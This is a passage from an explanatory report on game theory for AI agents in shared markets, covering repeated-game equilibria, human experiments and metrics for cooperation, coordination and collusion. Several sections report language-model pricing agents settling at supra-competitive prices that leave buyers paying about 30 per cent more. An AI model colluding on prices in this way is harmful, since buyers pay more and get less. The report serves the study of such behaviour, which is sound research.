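# Coordination failures among AI agents in shared markets, measured with repeated games

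## Markets as repeated games between AI agents

Firms have begun to hand market decisions to AI agents, which are programs that set prices, place bids or claim shares of a limited resource. When several agents act in the same market, each agent's earnings depend on the others' choices as well as its own, and the agents meet repeatedly. Economists use game theory to analyse decisions that depend on each other in this way. To study how AI agents behave in markets, researchers write down a small game whose solution is known from theory, let agents play it many times, and compare their play with the solution.

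Many of the agents in recent experiments are large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. Businesses have started to use them for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as early adopters. An older line of experiments uses Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error.

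### Two sellers, two prices

Suppose two sellers offer similar products. Each morning both post a price, high or low, without seeing the other's choice. The sellers are the players, "high" and "low" are their actions, and each seller's payoff is the profit it makes from a given combination of actions. The payoffs below come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), where Akata, Schulz and colleagues gave them to language models as an abstract choice between two options. The prices are added here as an illustration. The first number in each cell is seller A's payoff.

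| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A charges low** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B charges a high price, A earns 8 by also charging high and 10 by charging low. If B charges a low price, A earns 0 by charging high and 5 by charging low. A therefore earns more by charging low in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. So both charge low and earn 5, although each would earn 8 if both charged high.

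The pair "low, low" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own strategy. If only one seller switched to the high price, its payoff would fall from 5 to 0. The pair "high, high" is not an equilibrium of the single round, because either seller could raise its payoff from 8 to 10 by switching to the low price.

Economists call the single round, with its players, actions and payoffs, the stage game. Real sellers play the stage game day after day, which makes it a repeated game, where players can react to what happened in earlier rounds. The record of past rounds is the history, and a strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Always charge low" is a strategy, and so is "start high, stay high as long as the other seller does, and charge low for good after its first low price".

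Against a seller who follows that last rule, undercutting earns 10 instead of 8 in the current round and at most 5 instead of 8 in every later round. Whether undercutting is profitable overall depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A stream of payoffs π₀, π₁, π₂, … has a present value of π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …. Earning 8 per round forever is therefore worth 8/(1 − δ), which is 80 at δ = 0.9 and 16 at δ = 0.5. Patient sellers have more to lose from a price war, and in theory there is an exact threshold for how patient they must be for high prices to last.

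### Cooperation failure and coordination failure

The price table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied game in the field. Cooperating means charging the high price and defecting means charging the low one. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The result is a cooperation failure, in which all players end up worse off than they could be because each gains by deviating from the better outcome.

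Markets also go wrong where nobody has any reason to deviate. Imagine that a camera maker and a lens maker must each choose one of two mounts, J or F. Lenses that do not fit the cameras sell nothing. The camera maker does better with J and the lens maker with F, and with payoffs that Akata and colleagues also used, the table looks like this (camera maker's payoff first):

| | Lens maker picks J | Lens maker picks F |
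|---|---|---|
| **Camera maker picks J** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Camera maker picks F** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

This game is called the Battle of the Sexes. The dated name comes from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree over football and ballet. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Once the two firms have settled on J, the lens maker would lose its payoff of 7 by switching to F, even though it would have preferred that both choose F. Reaching a match is difficult because each firm has a different favourite and neither sees the other's choice. Over many rounds, the players can also take turns getting their favourite, which gives each an average of 8.5 per round. Akata and colleagues note that people often end up doing this.

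In a market-entry game the players need to choose differently. *The minority game* (2007) describes the standard form, which goes back to the economists Reinhard Selten and Werner Güth: a number of firms decide at the same moment whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. An entrant's payoff falls with the number of entrants, while staying out pays a fixed amount. *Computational Rationalization* (2013), a paper on predicting players' choices, uses data from a version with four players and fifty rounds, in which an entrant earns 10 − kE on average. E is the number of entrants, k measures how much each one costs the rest, and a player who stays out earns zero on average. With two firms and k = 6, the expected payoffs are:

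| | B enters | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, exactly one firm enters, and each firm would rather be the entrant. In the third, both firms use a mixed strategy, which means they choose at random, and each enters with probability 2/3. A firm that enters then earns 4 one time in three and −2 two times in three. This averages to zero, the same as staying out, so neither firm can gain by changing its odds. But the market has room for one seller, and it gets exactly one in only 4 rounds out of 9. Both firms enter in another 4, and neither enters in the remaining round.

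More firms make the problem harder. Suppose there are four firms and k = 4. An entrant earns 6 if it enters alone, 2 if two firms enter, −2 if three enter and −6 if all four enter. Exactly two should enter, but there are six possible pairs and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) classifies such games as congestion games, in which a resource, such as a road, loses value when too many players use it at once.

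A mismatched mount and an overcrowded market are coordination failures. The players miss an outcome that is better for all of them because their choices do not fit together, though none would gain by deviating from that outcome. The practical test is whether they would stay at the better outcome once they reached it. Two firms that both use mount J will stay with it without anyone watching them. Keeping prices high is a different problem, because each of two sellers at the high price will be tempted away from it.

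Cooperation failures and coordination failures need different remedies. To overcome a cooperation failure, the players need something that makes deviating unprofitable, such as the threat of low prices later. A message, a convention or a focal point can be enough to overcome a coordination failure. A focal point is an option that players choose because it stands out, without having agreed on it. An experimenter who labels both kinds of failure "the agents failed to cooperate" will often choose the wrong remedy.

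Repetition can add a coordination problem to the temptation to undercut. When patient sellers can sustain a high price by threatening a price war, it is an equilibrium of the repeated game for each to price high as long as the other does, but it is also an equilibrium for both to always price low. Each seller must therefore work out which of the two strategies the other is playing.

### Cooperation seen from the buyers' side

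None of the tables has an entry for the buyers. This matters little in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, which concerns two prisoners, but in a market, counting the buyers can change whether an outcome is judged good or bad. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) begins with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern and consider raising their prices together, which would make them both more money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this would count as cooperation, but in law it is collusion, which is banned because customers pay the higher prices.

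In the simulated market that Fish and colleagues built, two sellers each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit. At the Nash price, where neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, each charges about 1.47 and earns 22.29 per round. At the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, each charges about 1.92 and earns 33.75. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' profits by about half. The demand formula implies that each then sells about 37 units instead of 47, so agents with a perfect cooperation score in this market leave buyers paying about 30 per cent more per unit and getting over a fifth fewer units.

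Buyers, too, can gain or lose from successful coordination. They gain when it makes lenses fit cameras. But in the two-firm entry game, the outcome that suits the firms best leaves only one seller in the market. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016), which uses a game of the same form, describes the lone entrant's position as a monopoly.

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists disagree about what else the term should require. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. Algorithms can also set high prices by mistake, because they have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, and Calvano and colleagues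 expect firms to drop such algorithms quickly. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts high prices as collusion even if nobody designed them. The narrow definition is the better guide to whether high prices will last, though buyers pay just as much in either case.

### How an agent plays a round

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the experimenter's program has to describe the whole game in text every round. In the experiments of Akata and colleagues, this text is short. It states the points each player would win, with one sentence for each combination of choices. It then lists both players' past choices and earnings, and ends with a question about which option the model chooses. The program adds the answers to each player's history, sends the updated text back, and repeats this for ten rounds.

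Fish and colleagues give their pricing agents a fuller prompt (the text a model receives as input). It opens with instructions in everyday language, above all to maximise the user's profit in the long run. It then gives the cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and two files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, which hold the notes the model wrote in the previous round. The table after them lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds. The prompt ends with a form for the agent's observations, new plans, new insights and price, in that order. Once both agents have answered, the program calculates how much each one sells, adds a line to the table and starts the next round. One run lasts 300 rounds.

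In one sample prompt from the second round, the cost was $1 and the table had a single row: own price $1.50, competitor's price $2.76, 87.58 units sold, profit $43.79. In a sample from the tenth round, the notes in the INSIGHTS file recommended a price 25 to 50 cents below the competitor's. This may be harder than it sounds, because an agent sees only its competitor's past prices, and both agents had been lowering their prices together, to $1.85 each in round 8 and $1.80 each in round 9.

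The prompt's omissions matter as much as its contents. Players in the ten-round games see every payoff, while the pricing agents get no demand formula and have to infer from their own sales how buyers respond. Their instructions contain nothing about collusion or retaliation, and they aren't told that the competitor is also a program. They can communicate only through prices. The standard instructions use the phrase "the long run" instead of a discount factor.

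A Q-learning agent sets prices using a table, without reading any text. The table holds one value, Q, for each pair of situation and price. The agent usually picks the price with the highest value in the current situation and occasionally picks one at random. After each round, it replaces the value for the price it chose with (1 − α)Q + α(π + δ max Q′), where π is the profit it earned, δ is the discount factor, max Q′ is the highest value available in the next situation, and α, the learning rate, controls how much one round can change the estimate. Because each round updates only one cell of the table, the agents studied by Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their play settled. A language model has already been trained on large amounts of text, so it can choose a sensible price from the start.

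### Why researchers use games instead of market data

In a laboratory game, the researcher sets the payoffs and can therefore compute the Nash and monopoly prices before any agent moves. A researcher studying a real shop must first estimate its costs and how its customers respond to price, and an error in either estimate can make an ordinary price look collusive.

A simulated market also allows experiments that a real one does not. Fish and colleagues can return a finished run (one complete play from first round to last) to its state before a chosen round, replace the agent's notes with a different sentence, leave the price history unchanged, and see what price the agent sets. This gives them evidence about causes, which a record of prices alone rarely can. They can also restart the whole game under identical conditions. These repeated runs are necessary because a language model's answers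 vary at random, so the same prompt can yield different prices. Statistical analysis should count each run as one observation. The 300 rounds within a run are not independent, since every price becomes part of the history behind the next.

Field data would settle more, but little is available. Calvano and colleagues, writing about pricing algorithms in general, pointed out in 2020 that collusion is notoriously hard to detect from market outcomes and that firms typically do not disclose the details of their pricing software. Field data on language models are probably even scarcer, because firms began using them for pricing only recently. Laboratory markets are less realistic. Fish and colleagues say their own market is simple, misses many real-world complexities and covers only one fixed time horizon.

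## Which outcomes the theory predicts

Suppose the two sellers in the price table know that they will meet for exactly ten rounds. If both reason carefully and care only about their own profit, theory predicts low prices in all ten rounds, even though each can punish the other for undercutting.

### When the players know the last round

In the tenth and last round, a seller's choice can't affect its later earnings, so it charges the low price, which earns more whatever the other seller does. In round nine, both sellers can foresee that prices will be low in round ten regardless, so a high price would gain them nothing later and they charge the low price again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Economists call this backward induction. Each seller earns 50 over the ten rounds, but would have earned 80 if both had always charged the high price.

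The same prediction holds even for a thousand rounds, provided both sellers know which round is the last and each is sure the other will reason this way. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, studied what happens without that certainty. Suppose A sees a small chance that B is an odd sort of seller who keeps its price high until someone undercuts it. Even an ordinary B may then gain by behaving the same way, because A has a reason to keep its own price high for as long as B's reputation lasts. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in a long enough game, a tiny probability that a seller is odd in the right way can support any outcome that is possible when the game never ends.

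People learn to defect near the end of a finitely repeated game, though slowly. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) re-analysed five earlier experiments, with 340 participants in total, and ran a new one. In most conditions of the earlier experiments, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. But in games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose as people gained experience. Embrey and colleagues explain this by the strategies participants gradually learned, which were to cooperate as long as their partner did, up to some round of their own choosing, and to defect from then on. With more practice the first defection came earlier, as backward induction suggests. Simulations based on the data indicate that some cooperation could survive for a very long time where the payoffs favour it.

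The last round is also a useful test, because cooperating there cannot bring gains in later rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play ten-round games of this kind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, compared with a typical 10 to 20 per cent for people. That may reflect a preference for cooperation, or the model may not apply backward induction to the problem, and Affonso's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

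### When the end is open

Backward induction requires a fixed last round. Experimenters can remove it by deciding at random, after every round, whether the game continues. If the probability of another round is δ, a player who cares about its expected total payoff has the same incentives as one who plays forever with discount factor δ. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average.

High prices can now survive if both sellers play grim trigger, the economists' name for staying high until the other seller undercuts and charging low for good after that. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate (8), T the payoff from deviating alone (10) and P the payoff during the punishment (5). Against a grim-trigger opponent, a seller that always charges high earns

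R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns T once and P in every round after that, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Staying high is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the price table, the threshold for δ is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4. At that value, the gain of 2 today equals the discounted loss of 3 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 80 and undercutting is worth 55. At δ = 0.3, the values are about 11.4 and 12.1, so sellers undercut and the high price doesn't last. Waiting to undercut doesn't help a seller, because it faces the same comparison in every later round.

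The threat also has to be believable. Under grim trigger, both sellers charge the low price forever after the first low price. Since "low, low" is a Nash equilibrium of the single round, neither can gain by deviating from this punishment. Strategies that remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

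When sellers can choose among many prices, T is the profit from the best undercutting price, and each price between the Nash price and the monopoly price has its own threshold. The threshold usually rises with the number of sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit. Punishment is harder to organise when sellers cannot see one another's past prices.

### The folk theorem

The grim trigger argument goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971), where "supergame" is an older name for a repeated game. The argument applies to any outcome that gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. If the players are patient enough, the threat of returning to that equilibrium deters them from deviating from the better outcome.

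The folk theorem, so named because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, covers even more outcomes. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game can produce any average payoffs that the stage game makes possible, provided that each player gets more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the price table it is 5, because a seller facing a permanently low price can still earn 5 by charging a low price itself.

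The theory allows some odd arrangements. For example, A could undercut in every fourth round while B keeps its price high throughout. A would then average 8.5 and B would average 6. This is unfair to B, but a price war would pay each seller only 5. With grim-trigger punishments, both sellers will stick to the arrangement once δ reaches about 0.83.

In the price table, the low price is already the harshest punishment. In other games, players can push a deviator below its Nash payoff, for instance by selling so cheaply that everyone loses money, but the punishers need a reason to carry out the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this for two players by having both hold each other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to cooperating. Failing to punish also counts as a deviation and starts a new punishment. Three or more players may be unable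 to minimax one another simultaneously, so the proof for them needs an extra condition on the payoffs that makes it possible to reward players for having punished.

### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

The camera maker and the lens maker earn 10 and 7 if their mounts match and nothing otherwise. Their game has two equilibria in which the mounts match and a third in mixed strategies.

Let q be the probability that the lens maker picks J. The camera maker then expects 10q from J and 7(1 − q) from F. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires q = 7/17. By the same calculation, the camera maker must pick J with probability 10/17. The firms match with probability

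(10/17)(7/17) + (7/17)(10/17) = 140/289,

or about 48 per cent, and each earns 70/17, or about 4.1 per round. That is worse for both than either matching outcome. A firm that always gave in to the other would earn 7.

Taking turns, with J in odd rounds and F in even ones, pays each firm 8.5 on average, and it is an equilibrium even if both firms know that the game ends after round ten. A firm that departed from the schedule in any round would get 0 instead of 7 or 10, and it would gain nothing later because the other firm would keep to the schedule. Play in every round is an equilibrium of the stage game, so backward induction does not rule out taking turns. The equilibrium therefore does not depend on threats or on the firms being patient.

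Any fixed schedule of J and F is an equilibrium if both firms expect it, and ten rounds allow 1,024 such schedules. Always using J gives the camera maker 100 and the lens maker 70 over the ten rounds, while alternating between J and F gives each firm 85. The theory does not predict which schedule the firms will follow, or whose preferred option they will use first if they alternate.

If the stage game has several equilibria, players can cooperate against their short-term interest even when they know which round is last. Suppose a game has two rounds, and the last round has one equilibrium that pays each player 4 and another that pays each player 1. In the first round, cooperation pays each player 5 and deviating alone pays 6. The players can plan to finish with the good equilibrium if both cooperated and with the bad one otherwise. Deviating then gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round,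 so cooperation holds for any δ of at least 1/3. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore unravels because the stage game has only one equilibrium and the players know when the game ends.

### How players settle on one equilibrium

The theory does not rule out a worse outcome even when players have a clear common interest. Aumann and Sorin (1989) describe a game in which two players earn 2 each by matching on one option, 1 each by matching on the other, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to choose the worse option, each does best by choosing it too, so matching on that option is also an equilibrium.

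The economist Thomas Schelling proposed focal points as an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand, and a majority named Grand Central Station at noon. People choose Grand Central because they expect others to think of it, even though nothing in the payoffs favours it. Focal points can also arise by accident in an experiment. If the prompt always lists J first, two agents may match on J just because of its position, which is a good reason to randomise names and order, as Affonso did with the option labels.

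Past play can also lead players to expect the same outcome. Once the two firms have matched on J for several rounds, J is the natural guess for the next one, whether or not it stood out at first. A pattern that players follow because each expects the others to follow it is a convention, like driving on the right. Conventions are stable, but they can be unfair, and they can keep players at an outcome that is worse for all of them than another.

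Players can also use a shared signal. Suppose both firms see the same coin toss before each round and choose J after heads and F after tails. This is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that each player does best by following the signal as long as the others do. The firms match every time and expect 8.5 each, even if they play only once. The mixed equilibrium gives them less than half of that because they randomize separately and sometimes fail to match. Over many rounds, the players can use the round number instead of the coin, provided that both keep count. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that alternating between outcomes with the right frequencies approximates the same average payoffs.

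In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the danger of being the only one to cooperate also affects which equilibrium players reach. Suppose each seller chooses between grim trigger and always charging low. Its total payoffs, at two discount factors, are:

| | δ = 0.5, other plays grim trigger | δ = 0.5, other always low | δ = 0.9, other plays grim trigger | δ = 0.9, other always low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
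| **Grim trigger** | 16 | 5 | 80 | 45 |
| **Always low** | 15 | 10 | 55 | 50 |

Both discount factors are above 0.4, so each strategy is an equilibrium if both sellers use it, but grim trigger is much riskier at the lower discount factor. At δ = 0.5, a seller using grim trigger gains 1 if the other seller cooperates and loses 5 if it doesn't, so a seller should try it only if it believes the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 5/6. At δ = 0.9, the possible gain is 25 and the possible loss is still 5, so a probability of 1/6 is enough.

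Economists call cooperation risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. With these payoffs, that requires δ ≥ 0.7. The lone cooperator's payoff, here 0, affects this threshold but not the grim-trigger condition. If it were 4, cooperation would be risk-dominant from δ = 0.5.

### Testing the theory on people

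With so many equilibria, an experimenter cannot treat one as the theoretical prediction and count every departure as a mistake. Fudenberg and Maskin conceded in 1993 that the theory "does not make sharp predictions". It does supply reference points, such as the payoffs from the stage-game equilibrium and from full cooperation. It also predicts differences between conditions. Players should cooperate less when they know which round is last than when the game is open-ended, and less below the threshold than above it.

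In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) use the theory this way for pricing agents. They use a grim-trigger model to derive how patience should affect prices, then change the time horizon in the prompt and check whether prices move in the predicted direction. They do not claim that the agents compute equilibria. The standard prompt of Fish and colleagues gives no discount factor, so there is no value to compare with a threshold.

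For people, the comparisons mostly come out as predicted. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Their main data set covers 15 papers and 2,415 participants, who each played several repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated in the first round:

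| | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium | Cooperation not risk-dominant | Cooperation risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1st repeated game** | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| **7th repeated game** | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| **15th repeated game** | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Experience widens the gap, at first mainly because people stop cooperating where cooperation cannot last. The figures for the fifteenth game come from fewer than half of the participants because many experiments were shorter. The averages also combine experiments with very different results. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, cooperation stays about as low as in a single-round game when it is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. Even risk dominance does not guarantee that most people cooperate, and rates are high only where the payoffs and the discount factor make cooperation fairly low-risk. These data fit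 poorly with the common assumption in economics that firms will coordinate on the most profitable equilibrium available to them.

Evidence on the effect of knowing which round is last is a little less consistent. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length. People cooperated significantly more when the end was random, even though the expected length was the same. The survey also reports an experiment on contributions to a public good, in which a random ending did not raise contributions. However, contributions fell more between the first round and the last when players knew when the game would end.

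The survey also suggests that early experiments found little effect of repetition because participants played only one repeated game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent lifts first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. A language model that starts each run with no memory of earlier runs is in some ways always playing its first game, although its training text probably included a lot about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

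Expectations carry over from one partner to the next. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a partner if their previous partner, usually a different person, had opened with cooperation. A long previous game had a similar but smaller effect. This is roughly how one would expect a convention to spread, and it means a few early encounters can move two groups with identical payoffs towards different equilibria.

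Most people's play fits one of three simple strategies: always defect, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Together these made up the majority of strategies in 15 of the 17 conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette list. Tit-for-tat is the more common of the two cooperative strategies in most of them, even though it is not subgame perfect. Suppose both sellers use it and A charges the low price once by mistake. B charges low in the next round while A returns to the high price, and the two keep undercutting each other in turn, earning an average of 5 each. With the payoffs in the price table, B would earn more by ignoring the lapse whenever δ is above 0.25. People retaliate anyway, so a researcher who looks only for grim trigger's permanent price war will miss much of the punishment.

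## How experiments score cooperation and coordination

Two tit-for-tat sellers who keep undercutting each other in turn have a cooperation rate of 50 per cent, because half of all their choices are cooperative. Yet they earn no more than sellers who never cooperate. With the payoffs from the price table, very different pairs of sellers can have the same cooperation rate:

| How the sellers play | Cooperation rate | Rounds in which both cooperate | Average payoff each |
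|---|---|---|---|
| Undercut each other in turn | 50% | 0% | 5 |
| Toss separate coins | 50% | 25% | 5.75 |
| Both high in half the rounds, both low in the rest | 50% | 50% | 6.5 |

A cooperation rate needs a benchmark, such as the equilibrium prediction or the rate among people who play the same game. An average over ten rounds doesn't show when cooperation stopped. A grim-trigger player, who cooperates until its partner defects and then defects in every later round, scores 100 per cent with a partner who always cooperates. So does a player who would cooperate with anybody. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to add a partner who defects.

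For the camera maker and the lens maker, the equivalent score is the matching rate, the share of rounds in which both pick the same mount. Players who choose by coin toss match in 50 per cent of rounds, and players who follow the mixed equilibrium match in 48 per cent, so a rate near 50 per cent doesn't show coordination. A high rate may just reflect a shared habit. Two models that each pick J nine times in ten, regardless of earlier rounds, match in 82 per cent of rounds.

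Agents can also get better at matching each other's choices during a game, which an overall average hides. *FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework for testing language models in games, tracks matching round by round in the Battle of the Sexes. By the end of the game, Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated on average, while Claude 3.5 came close to matching every time.

### Earnings and limited capacity

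Another score divides what the players earned by the most they could have earned together. In the price table, the maximum is 16 per round, and sellers who always charge the low price earn 10, so they score 62.5 per cent without ever cooperating. Players who each choose by coin toss in the Battle of the Sexes score 50 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what equilibrium play and random play would earn.

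When agents draw on a limited resource, the usual score is the overload rate, the share of rounds in which requests exceed capacity. This rate does not measure wasted capacity, so agents that never request anything score perfectly even though they get nothing done. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, therefore also consider how far demand exceeds capacity and how much capacity is wasted. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) focuses on this waste.

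The overload rate also depends on how scarce the resource is. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that overload fell to near zero when capacity was plentiful. A useful benchmark is how often agents choosing at random would overload the same resource. For example, if three agents each request a resource with probability 1/3 and it has room for one, they would overload it in 25.9 per cent of rounds.

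### Profits, prices and buyers

Most of the pricing experiments in this report use a market that Calvano and colleagues designed and Fish and colleagues adopted for language models. Buyers choose between the sellers' products and buying nothing. With n sellers, the share of buyers who choose seller i follows the logit demand formula:

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((a − pₙ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

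Here pᵢ is seller i's price, a = 2 is the quality of each product and a₀ = 0 is the value of buying nothing. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. The smaller μ is, the more buyers a small price cut attracts. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller i's profit is πᵢ = (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

A seller that raises its price earns more per sale, but some buyers switch to its competitor and others buy nothing. These effects balance when pᵢ − 1 = μ/(1 − qᵢ). With two sellers, this gives a Nash price of about 1.47, at which each serves 47 per cent of buyers. Sellers who maximise their joint profit need to consider only the buyers who leave the market, so their condition is p − 1 = μ/(1 − 2q), where 1 − 2q is the share who buy nothing. This gives a monopoly price of about 1.925. Profit per seller is 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues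 report profits on a scale 100 times larger.

The collusion index places the sellers' average profit π̄ between these benchmarks:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

If both sellers charge 1.80, each serves 40.8 per cent of buyers and earns 0.8 × 0.408 = 0.327. The index is then (0.327 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.9. The table gives the results for other prices, assuming both sellers charge the same:

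| Price | Profit per seller | Collusion index | Price index | Consumer-surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.35 | 0.223 | 0.00 | 1.94 | −0.58 |
| 3.00 | 0.035 | −1.64 | 3.38 | −0.82 |

At a price of 3.00, only about 3.5 per cent of buyers buy anything, and the sellers earn far less than they would by competing. The collusion index is therefore well below zero, even though buyers are worse off than under a monopoly. The index is even more misleading at a price of 2.35, where profit is the same as at the Nash price but buyers pay 60 per cent more.

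*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) supplements the profit index, Δ, with a price index that applies the same formula to prices, and sorts each run into one of five categories. A run is near-monopoly if Δ is at least 0.6, partly collusive if Δ is between 0.15 and 0.6, and near-Nash if Δ is at or below 0.15 and prices are in the normal range. It is over-priced if the average price is more than 0.3 above the monopoly price, and below cost if the average price is under 0.95. A market priced at 2.35 therefore counts as over-priced. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Two sellers charging 2.20 would count as partly collusive, with a profit index of 0.53, although their price is higher than a monopolist's.

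The price index ignores how much each seller sells. If one seller charges 1.47 and the other 3.00, the price index is about 1.7, but nearly everyone who buys pays 1.47. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, accounts for this better. Under logit demand, it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula, up to a constant. Lee rescales it to 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price, and the market in this example scores about 0.6 on that scale.

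Consumer surplus can be high even when competition is unhealthy. If both sellers charged 0.90, the index would be 2.4, but they would lose money on every sale and could not keep that price for long.

### Whose turn it is

Suppose two agents compete for a single prize in each of eight rounds, and exactly one of them wins each time. In the Battle of the Sexes, winning would mean that both firms use your favourite mount. Efficiency is the share of the available reward that the agents collect, and fairness is the lowest number of wins divided by the highest. The last column gives the main alternation score from *The Coordination Gap*:

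| Winner in each round | Efficiency | Fairness | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A B B A A B B A | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| A A A A B B B B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| A A A A A A A A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

This version of the fairness ratio leaves out agents that never win, so even a complete monopoly has a fairness of 1. But if the ratio included them, a single agent among ten that never won would bring the score down to zero, however evenly the other nine shared.

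*The Coordination Gap* takes as its standard perfect alternation, in which each of n agents wins exactly once in every n consecutive rounds. To calculate the score, one slides a window of n rounds along the record, gives each position a weight and averages the weights. The weight is

(f/τ)² × [(n − Y₁) + … + (n − Yₙ)] / [n(n − 1)],

where f is the number of different agents that reach the prize in the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the arrivals in each round. With two agents and no ties, "A, B" gets a weight of 1 and "A, A" gets (1/2)² = 0.25. Ties lower the weight. Suppose that, with three agents, B wins, then C wins, then A and B arrive together. All three agents have reached the prize in four arrivals, so the weight is (3/4)² × 5/6, or about 0.47.

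The score rewards regularity as well as fairness. In the second row of the table, each agent wins once in every successive pair of rounds, which most people would call fair, but the score is only 0.68. *The Coordination Gap* recommends reporting the alternation score beside efficiency and fairness because the alternation score doesn't measure how much the agents earn.

The paper's own experiment shows why this matters. Agents race for one prize, and an agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several arrive together, each gets a smaller reward, and if all do, nobody gets anything. Q-learning agents that could see who had won the previous race took turns less well than agents moving at random:

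| Agents | Efficiency, random play | Fairness, random play | Alternation, random play | Alternation, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The random agents scored well on fairness even though they were not coordinating. The learners also scored well on conventional measures. With five agents, the lowest total reward among those that earned anything was 96 per cent of the highest. Their alternation score rose early in training, while they were still trying many random actions, then fell as they settled into patterns that concentrated the wins. The experiment used one set of learning parameters and one family of games, so it does not show that Q-learning always fails at taking turns. It also did not test language models.

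### Unable or unwilling

An agent that contributes little to a group may be unwilling to help or bad at the task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to separate these causes in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) by automating one half of the task at a time.

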